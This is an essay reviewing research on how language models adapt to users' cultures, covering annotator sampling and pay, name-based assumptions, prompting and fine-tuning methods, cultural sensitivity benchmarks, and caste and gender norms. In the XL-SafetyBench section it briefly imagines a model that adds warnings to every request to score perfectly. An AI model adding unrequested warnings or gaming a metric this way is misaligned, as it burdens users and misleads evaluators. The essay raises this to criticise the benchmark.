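The number of people needed to label data for a group depends on how far its members agree. If 90 per cent of a language's speakers consider a certain verb ending rude to a teacher, the majority of five speakers chosen at random will share that view 99 per cent of the time. If members are split 60 to 40 over whether a joke about their religion is demeaning, the majority of five will match the wider majority only 68 per cent of the time, and even when it does, the view of the other 40 per cent will disappear from the data. The five native speakers who reviewed TaarofBench were therefore probably enough to catch unnatural scenarios, but five would be too few to establish how Iranians feel about divorce.

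Who takes part matters as well as how many people do. The published age breakdown for the 13-country survey lists no Nigerians over 34, so the survey's evidence about which prayers Nigerians want kept out of AI comes entirely from younger adults. Many projects also require good English, which in many countries favours people with more schooling and people who live in cities.

Minority raters need to be recruited deliberately, because a random sample would have to include 1,250 people to yield 100 members of a group that makes up 8 per cent of the population. The American part of DICES instead aimed for equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and white raters, so that each group's ratings could be analysed separately. This is better than a single national sample, although each group still had only 20 to 25 people after quality checks. Van Liemt and colleagues warn that national averages can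 erase minorities and create new stereotypes. The same could happen to women or dissenters within a minority if a developer reduced the group's ratings to one score.

Asking people what their culture thinks, as the PLURAL evaluation did, invites them to report the best-known view and leave out their own. If developers instead collect personal judgements, with enough background on each person to compare groups, they can see when a group is divided. If nearly all the group members who read a description find it demeaning and outsiders don't, the members' view should usually prevail. If the members are divided, no way of weighting their answers can produce a single group opinion, and the model should describe the disagreement.

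### What annotators are owed

Annotators' pay varies widely. Annotators for Community Alignment earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, so wages for all 1,500 people came to roughly £16,000. Re³Culture paid about $15 per participant-hour in China and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore, but this included the recruitment companies' costs, so participants received less. Adjusting pay to local prices is defensible for ordinary labelling, but harder to defend when a project recruits people for judgements only they can supply, since a Nigerian's knowledge of Nigeria isn't worth less to the developer than an American's knowledge of America.

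Kirk and colleagues point out that the people whose feedback makes these models work don't usually share in the profits. An hourly wage gives annotators no say over how their judgements are used. Communities that license their recordings can set conditions on use, and annotators could negotiate a share of the benefits or a right to see how a developer combined their votes. Crediting annotators by name is riskier. D3CODE set no recruitment quota for non-binary people because collecting that information isn't safe in many countries, and a public list of which annotators found which religious jokes offensive could also endanger people. Crediting a group, and naming only those who want it, avoids most of this danger.

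Annotators also need protection from the material. In the part of DICES that used only American raters, each of the 123 read 350 conversations designed to provoke a chatbot, and experts judged more than half of those conversations to be harmful or debatable. Giving more weight to the people a text describes increases their share of this work, and a small group has few members to read the insults aimed at it. At a minimum, a developer should warn people before they start, limit how much each person reads, and let them skip an item without losing pay. Skipping can distort the labels, since the people most hurt by a text may be the most likely to skip it, and the remaining labels would then make it look milder than it is. The developer should therefore record each skip, with a reason if the annotator wants to give one, rather than treat it as missing data.

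## How should a model adapt to a user's culture?

Well-labelled data can teach a model what Koreans or Nigerians tend to find respectful, but the model must still determine whether a particular user wants to be treated as Korean or Nigerian. A model that never adapts gives everyone its default, which on many subjects is Western. A model that adapts to a user's apparent nationality will sometimes get the country wrong, and it can stereotype the user even when it gets the country right.

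### What models infer from a name

Chatbots often know a user's name and little else. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, cite a finding by OpenAI that the most common item in its chatbot's stored memories is the user's name. They took 900 popular first names, 30 from each of 30 countries, and told four open models "My name is ..." before asking for suggestions about food, clothing and traditions. Another model judged whether each answer favoured a particular culture. Because models favour some cultures even without a name (mostly Japan and India here), the researchers subtracted that default:

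adjusted bias = share of answers favouring the culture with the name − share without it

Adding a Korean or Russian name made Llama more likely to give suggestions from that culture, with an adjusted bias between 0.4 and 0.5. With Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names, the adjusted bias was below zero for both Llama and Aya, so adding a Filipino name made Filipino suggestions slightly less likely. A Korean user may therefore get Korean suggestions they don't want, while a Filipino user who would welcome Filipino suggestions may get generic ones.

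Models also tended to link a shared name to one dominant country. Suggestions for "Mark" leaned American in 10.1 per cent of cases and Canadian in 1.0 per cent, while those for "Maria" leaned Mexican in 11.5 per cent and Brazilian in 3.0 per cent. Population might explain the gap for "Mark", since the United States has about eight times as many people as Canada, but it doesn't explain the gap for "Maria", since Brazil has more people than Mexico.

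The effect is probably weaker in real conversations. The prompts included only the user's name and, right next to it, a request for help, which may have made the name seem relevant. The models were also small, and every prompt was in English. Pawar and colleagues recommend that models state the assumptions they make about a user, so that the user can correct them.

### Four policies for one wedding

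A user named Ji-woo might write in English, "Help me plan my wedding ceremony." Ji-woo may live in Seoul, be an American whose grandparents emigrated from Korea, or have grown up in France with adoptive Catholic parents. A model could follow any of four policies.

| Policy | What the model does | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Asks which traditions, if any, to include | Ji-woo decides | Tiresome if every request starts this way |
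| Offer several | Sketches ceremonies from a few traditions | Ji-woo may find something new | The model's habits decide which traditions appear |
| Follow explicit cues only | Gives a general plan unless Ji-woo has mentioned a tradition | A name doesn't trigger a stereotype | The "general" plan may be a Western wedding |
| Infer from indirect cues | Plans a Korean ceremony | Quick, and right for many users | Wrong for the others |

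Whether to ask or guess depends partly on the stakes. If a guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs k and a question costs c, then guessing is better only when

(1 − p) × k < c

If a wedding plan based on the wrong culture would annoy a user 20 times as much as being asked a question, the model should guess the user's culture only when it is more than 95 per cent sure. A name alone seldom justifies that much confidence. Wrongly guessing that someone wants prices in euros does little harm, so the model can infer the currency without asking.

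The formula adds up harms without regard to who bears them. Every service that followed the same rule would guess wrong about the Ji-woo who grew up in France. Each mistake is small, but together they suggest that people with her name aren't quite French, which injures what Neuhäuser calls social dignity.

Asking can do similar damage if the model asks only people with foreign-sounding names, much as the airport guards stopped only some travellers. "Are you Korean?" also reveals the model's guess. The model could instead ask, "Are there any family or religious traditions you'd like to include?", which suits Ji-woo and Mark equally well.

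For a wedding, that open question seems best, perhaps with a short outline that doesn't depend on the answer. If Ji-woo has already asked for a Korean ceremony, the model should plan one. Offering several traditions suits someone who is browsing. On small matters, the model can guess and say that it guessed.

### Telling a model which country to answer for

Following an explicit cue is hard because the model has to change its answer by the right amount. The simplest method is cultural prompting, which means adding a line such as "You are a citizen of Jordan" before the question. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) report in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* that, in the study by Tao and colleagues, this brought the later GPT models' answers closer to survey answers for 71 to 81 per cent of countries but didn't help for the rest.

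*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* repeats the test on five open models and adds an automated version using DSPy, a tool that optimises the wording of prompts. One model generates instructions, the target model answers the ten questions used to make the map of values, and the program keeps the instruction that puts the answers closest to each country's position. The researchers tuned each prompt on 80 per cent of the countries and tested it on the rest. The table gives average distances on the map and, for DSPy, shows the set-up that did best overall.

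| Model | No country named | Hand-written prompt | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Naming the country in a plain sentence helped every model on average. DSPy usually helped more, but for Llama 3.3 the plain sentence worked better, and for Gemma 3 three of the four DSPy set-ups did worse than the plain sentence. Some prompts improved the average but made the model match particular countries less closely.

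The program was tested on new countries but with the same ten survey questions, so the prompt it tuned may not improve advice about a wedding. Distances on this map are also unreliable. The prompt "You are a citizen of Jordan" tells the model to impersonate a typical Jordanian, when the purpose is to help a Jordanian user. "The user lives in Amman and is planning a small wedding" would be a better instruction, but a survey score can't show whether it works.

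### Training on survey answers

Developers can also change the model itself. Czolgowski and Iyasele asked three models how important God is in life, on a scale from 1 to 10. The prompts described 63 kinds of people from the United States, China and Slovakia, who differed in age, sex and education. Each model answered 100 times for each kind of person, and the researchers compared the spread of its answers with that of real respondents:

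W = (1/9) × Σ |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|, for k from 1 to 9

F(k) is the share of answers at k or below. W is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they are at opposite ends of the scale. If everyone in a group answered 10 and the model always answered 7, W would be 3/9, or 0.33. Unlike a comparison of averages, this measure penalises a model that always gives a middling answer when the group is divided.

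They then fine-tuned two of the models, each on the groups it had matched worst. The training examples were those groups' most common answers to other survey questions, none about religion. For Bielik, a Polish model, the five groups were all American, and their distances fell by 16.8 per cent on average. But the distances for the 23 Chinese groups rose by 50.2 per cent on average, and the match worsened for 20 of them. The match improved for most Slovak groups, though the training data included none of their answers.

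Czolgowski and Iyasele think Bielik learned something general about how these Americans answer surveys, and then applied it to everyone. It may simply have learned to give higher numbers, which would bring its answers closer to those of religious Americans and fairly religious Slovaks, but further from those of the Chinese, about half of whom answered 1. Either way, the change affected more than the people it was meant for, even though every prompt named the country. The other model, Qwen3-4B from China, got worse on four of its own five target groups.

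These percentages come from one survey question in three countries, so they may not carry over to other subjects. It is still worth checking every group after such training, because the average change across the groups outside the training set was small and not statistically significant, which hid the side effect. Training a separate version for each country, as in PLURAL, avoids the side effect but requires someone to decide which version Ji-woo gets.

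### Training a model to notice the cue

In *CoCoA*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models when to adapt as well as how. They used CAMeL and Camellia, which compare a local item with a Western one in the same sentence. Their example compares *sikhye*, a sweet Korean rice drink, with espresso in two sentences, one with a cultural cue ("A representative Korean dessert drink ...") and one without ("Alone at home, drinking ...").

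The model scores both drinks in both sentences during a single training step. If g is the local drink's score minus the Western one's, the two main penalties are

with a cue: −log σ(g/τ)

without a cue: (g/κ)²

Here σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and τ and κ are constants that set the scale. The penalty for sentences with a cue shrinks as the model favours *sikhye* more strongly, and the penalty for sentences without a cue is zero when the model favours neither drink. A model that favoured *sikhye* everywhere would have a low first penalty but a high second one, so it has to use the cue to keep both low. A third penalty discourages the model from changing its original behaviour in sentences without a cue.

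The Cultural Bias Score measures how often a model favors the Western item. Lee and colleagues aim for a score of 0 with a cultural cue and 50 without one. Across four models and ten languages, CoCoA lowered the score with a cue from 43 to 24 and left the score without a cue at 50.2. The test items and sentences were new to the models, and Llama's results on five general benchmarks fell by less than half a point.

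Older methods that try to remove bias everywhere did much worse. For Llama in Korean, one such method, BiasEdit, cut the score with a cue from 47.0 to 20.8, but the score without a cue also dropped, to 21.8. In effect, the model had learned to prefer Korean items whether or not the sentence contained a cue.

A score of 24 means the models still favor the Western item almost a quarter of the time in sentences where it makes no sense. The average of 50.2 includes scores that were too low, such as 36.0 for Llama in Vietnamese, and too high, such as 58.6 for Mistral in Korean. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters and only filled in blanks, so nobody knows yet whether the method improves stories or advice. The method also needed separate training for each language.

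The target of 50 is also a policy choice. The sentence about drinking alone at home is in Korean, which is a fairly strong hint about the writer's culture. Treating the sentence as neutral means adapting only to explicit cues. That seems reasonable for drinks, since plenty of Koreans have coffee at home, but an even split between Korean and Western funeral customs would be odd in a reply to someone writing in Korean.

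### Problems the user doesn't mention

Sometimes the country is clear and the user still can't ask the right question, because they don't know that a norm exists. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, tested whether models speak up in such cases. A model with web search proposed sensitive points for each of ten countries, such as the Turkish view that throwing bread away is disrespectful. Two native speakers per country helped choose 20 of them, and each became five scenarios in which the user asks for help with something larger and mentions the offending detail in passing. The Cultural Sensitivity Rate is

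100 × (relevant replies that notice the problem) / (all relevant replies)

Ten leading models from early 2026 averaged 49.9 per cent, from 11.5 for Llama 4 Maverick to 76.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did best on American scenarios (69.5 per cent) and worst on Indian ones (37.7). With short queries that contained little besides the offending plan, the average rose to 83.2 per cent. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from not detecting the problem rather than from lacking the knowledge, as with the Indian stories in *TALES*.

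The score has a serious gap, though, because every scenario contains a violation. A model that warned everyone about everything would get 100 per cent. Users would find such a model exhausting, and its constant warnings about what Turks or Indians can't tolerate would themselves be stereotypes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the scenarios and Gemini 3 Flash screened them, which may have raised the scores of models from those two families.

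### Do home-built models know their own culture better?

Governments often justify supporting national models by saying they will understand local life. Choi and colleagues tested 27 such models, each on scenarios from its own country. Eight scored zero, and the best, the Korean model EXAONE, scored 30 per cent. The ten leading models averaged 59.8 per cent on the same Korean scenarios.

Model size explains some of this, since models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 1.1 per cent and those with more than 50 billion averaged 13.8 per cent. But Mistral Large 3, a leading model built in France, scored only 11 per cent on the French scenarios. Perhaps some developers train their models to do the task without comment, in which case a low score is weak evidence of what the model knows.

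Exam questions test knowledge more directly. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) used questions from citizenship tests, school exams and similar sources in six languages. On the Korean questions, GPT-4o scored 87.6 per cent and HyperClovaX, built by the Korean company Naver, scored 71.7. A Thai model trailed GPT-4o by about 27 points on the Thai questions. A locally built model beat GPT-4o only on the Chinese questions, where Qwen2-72B scored 85.3 per cent and GPT-4o scored 81.7. Still, HyperClovaX beat the large French and Chinese models by about 15 points in Korean, so local development did help. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

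Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, separate what a model knows about a place from how well it handles the language. They gave about 80 models questions in English and in 13 other languages, some about local culture and some that need no local knowledge, and estimated each model's ability on a common scale. Then they calculated

knowledge gap = (local language − English, on cultural questions) − (local language − English, on general questions)

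On average, models did 0.48 better in Chinese than in English on cultural questions but 0.44 worse on general ones, a gap of 0.92. The gap was positive in 98 per cent of model-language pairs. Raw scores often understate a model's knowledge of a place in the local language, because weak command of the language lowers the scores.

The gap was larger for models built in the region, by 0.70 for Chinese, 0.60 for Arabic and 0.30 for French. This only partly supports the case for local development, because the gap compares a model's results in the local language with its own results in English. A locally built model could have a large gap and still perform worse than GPT-5.4 in both languages. *MSQA* (2026), a test of factual questions written natively in each language, includes a small comparison in French that also favours local training data, but the models compared differ in too many other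 ways to isolate the cause.

Local data helps, but so far it hasn't made up for the leading companies' advantage in scale. For accurate knowledge of Thai customs, giving Thai text to a very large model will probably work better than building a small Thai one. A country may still want its own model so that it can control the rules the model follows, but that is a separate argument, which a good score on a culture test doesn't support.

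### Norms that rank people

Adapting to a local norm can also mean helping one person slight another. A father in northern India might ask a model for a seating plan for his daughter's wedding that seats the Dalit guests, who belong to castes once treated as untouchable, apart from everyone else. The custom exists and the request is clear, so all four policies would let the model comply.

The model can explain the custom of seating guests by caste to a student, or warn a visitor about it, without slighting anyone. Writing the seating plan is different because it puts the ranking into effect and harms guests who had no part in the request. The model should probably plan the rest of the wedding, but decline to separate the guests by caste and say why. On Darwall's account, it owes the guests that refusal and the father a reason for it.

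Models can't reject every norm that ranks people, or they would have to stop using Korean honorifics. Ranking by age is easier to accept because nearly everyone moves up in time, and a junior employee addressed in a plainer form is still treated as a colleague. Caste is fixed at birth, and seating guests separately by caste treats some of them as unfit company for the others.

Adapting to a user's culture is harder when a request involves gender roles. If a bride asks for a vow to obey her husband, she is deciding about her own life, and a model that lectured her would be condescending. Her family may have pressed her into asking, and the model has no way to tell, but it can mention once that other vows are common. If the groom asks for the same vow on her behalf, the model could write a draft and suggest that he show it to her.

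A model should take similar care with local law. The *XL-SafetyBench* scenarios cover blasphemy laws and laws against insulting a monarch, and a model should warn a user who is about to break one. It should also tell a gay traveller if a country punishes same-sex relationships, without saying that the law is right.

Some evidence suggests that adaptation and equal respect conflict in practice. *Prompt Programming* describes a study by Zhou and colleagues that compared models' answers with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and regional charters. Models that were less aligned with Western populations varied their answers more between cultures, but more of those answers conflicted with human rights principles. Because the study compared different models, weaker safety training could explain both results. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that bringing a model's answers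 closer to a national average has no downside.

### Who may set the rule?

Users have the best claim to decide how a model adapts when the answer concerns only their own lives. The father at the wedding has no such claim to decide for his guests, so someone else has to limit how far the model adapts to him.

A rule that let each state define respect for its culture would give the most power to the states that tolerate the least dissent. An elected government has some right to speak for its citizens, but governments also appeal to national respect to silence people, as Turkish prosecutors did with Orhan Pamuk.

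If developers set the limit, a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, decide which customs are acceptable. Many people would call that another colonial imposition, and sometimes they would be right. The charge is weak in the case of caste, because India's own constitution abolished untouchability in 1950 and Dalits had campaigned against it since long before then. Refusing to draw up a plan that seats Dalits apart takes a side in an Indian argument, but so does drawing it up. Where the law ranks people, a developer can't appeal to the law and has to rely on something like the UNESCO declaration's limit on appeals to cultural diversity.

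Developers could also ask the public to help write a model's principles. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who trained a model to follow principles gathered from members of the public. It showed less bias on nine social dimensions, and its score on a general knowledge test stayed within 0.1 per cent of the original model's. So public drafting is feasible, but it doesn't settle whose view prevails. In a national vote on caste, the majority could outvote the people ranked lowest, just as 80 annotators can outvote 20.

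The most defensible approach is probably for developers to publish a narrow limit on cultural adaptation, written with help from the people ranked lowest in the culture, and to leave everything else to users. Some cases would still be hard. Many Indian families advertise for a bride or groom of their own caste, and a user might ask a model to write the advertisement. People may marry whom they like, but the advertisement also excludes people of every other caste. Developers could reasonably allow or refuse such requests, and a published rule would at least let Dalits and the families concerned see the decision and object to it.
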